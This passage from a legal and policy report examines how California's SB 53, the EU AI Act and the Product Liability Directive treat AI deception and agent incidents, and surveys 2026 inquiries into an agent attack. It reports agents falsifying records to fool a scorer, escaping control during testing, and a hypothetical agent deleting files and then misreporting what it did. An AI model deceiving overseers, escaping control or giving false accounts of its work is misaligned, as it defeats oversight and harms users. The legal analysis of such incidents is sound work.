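A law can also give an AI system's deception legal consequences without treating the system as guilty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". One such incident is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

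The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but only those made by the developer.

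In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face attack fell under this duty. They note that the other three kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, which left only deception. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack. They wrote in July, before investigators had published the contents of the agents' transcripts. The table compares their reasoning with the later evidence.

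| Requirement | Arnold and Llerena in July 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Possible, but nothing public showed that the agents had tried to hide what they did | Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified records to fool a scorer |
| It happened outside a test designed to provoke deception | Arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability | No change |
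| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The hardest to meet, because the losses were limited and nobody was injured | California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

The falsified records strengthen the case on the first requirement. The scorer that the agents were trying to fool did not exist, but the Act's phrase "to subvert" suggests that aiming to subvert controls through deception is enough. The evidence on the third requirement is weaker, because all 80 losses of control could have been minor.

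The words "to subvert" also raise the question of purpose again. Before reporting, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceiving it or had made a mistake. Hundreds of replays failed to settle that question for Mythos 5. Getting it wrong matters much less here than in a criminal trial, because the result is a short report rather than a conviction. But the developer makes the first judgment itself, and it has an obvious reason to call the incident a mistake.

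Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception until someone has investigated it, and that reports are supposed to supply that information. They would still require developers to report deception, but would also require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures, whether or not they involved deception. Developers could combine minor incidents in anonymised periodic reports, so that they are not penalised for looking hard for problems. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap.

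SB 53 also covers deception only when the AI system deceives its developer. Replit's agent misinformed a customer, and Mythos 5's fake identities were meant to fool a stranger, so neither case would count under this heading, however serious the harm.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe.

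### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, regardless of whether the system deceived anyone. An incident qualifies if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure.

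Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has had power to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving these models.

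This would cover some false reports that SB 53 does not. If a hospital's agent wrongly reported that it had sent out an urgent test result and a patient died, the death would make the incident reportable, whatever the reason for the false report. It is less certain that the Hugging Face attack would be covered, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

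### When the main witness is the product

People harmed by an AI agent often have little evidence except the agent's own account, which may be false. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help some of them. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

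Suppose a woman in Ghent asks a storage company's AI agent to delete duplicate files from her account. It deletes the only copies of twelve years of family videos and reports that it removed only duplicates. By the time she notices, the company's recovery period has expired. The agent first tells her it was careless, and later that the videos never existed.

She would start by asking the court to order the company to disclose its logs. To get that order, she needs only enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as old emails that mention the videos. The court can order the company to present the logs in a form she can understand, and can protect the company's trade secrets. If the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

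The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if such defects typically cause that kind of loss. If the technology is so complex that she still has excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to her loss, she only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

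She never has to show whether the agent lied. Its two contradictory accounts help make her claim plausible, even though neither is reliable, and the logs can then replace both as evidence. A company that kept no logs might avoid the first presumption because it has nothing to disclose. But the lack of logs would make it easier for her to argue that proof is excessively difficult, which partly answers the worry that liability gives companies a reason to record less.

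The Directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely because the lift had learned its behaviour. It could still argue that no scientific or technical knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence.

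Few of the victims described so far would benefit from the Directive. Only human beings can claim, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. That excludes the veterinary practice, the seafood wholesaler, Lemkin's customer database and PocketOS. Even the woman in Ghent might recover little, because compensation for lost data covers financial loss, and whether it also covers sentimental value depends on national law.

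The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have done more for businesses by giving them similar help with evidence in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so businesses must rely on their contracts and on national law.

### The official inquiries of 2026

American officials have mostly used older consumer protection laws. California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. Alabama had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, after fifteen states jointly demanded records and tighter controls. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection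 violations. Axios reported later that month that the Commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The Commission seems to have brought no case so far.

California is the first of these to sue. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because the test environment was flawed. This argument addresses the right issue, because AB 316 still lets a defendant dispute foreseeability. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

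The complaint says that the models can behave deceptively, but it seeks penalties for OpenAI's own alleged deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state can compare those statements with OpenAI's policies and records without working out what any agent believed. Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

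Four advocacy groups filed a wider suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police, which officials attributed to an Anthropic model. The groups want a court order against the companies, which would not require proof of what the model knew.

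The officials' main difficulty has been getting information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, the state had to sue while knowing little about most of the 80 losses of control, and would have learned about them earlier under a broader reporting duty.

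Regulators can act faster when a company needs their permission to operate. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations, without anyone having to decide whether the cars were at fault. Lansing (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that Waymo then withdrew them from highways in its other markets too. OpenAI doesn't need a permit to test a model, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has to ask a judge to restrict its experiments.
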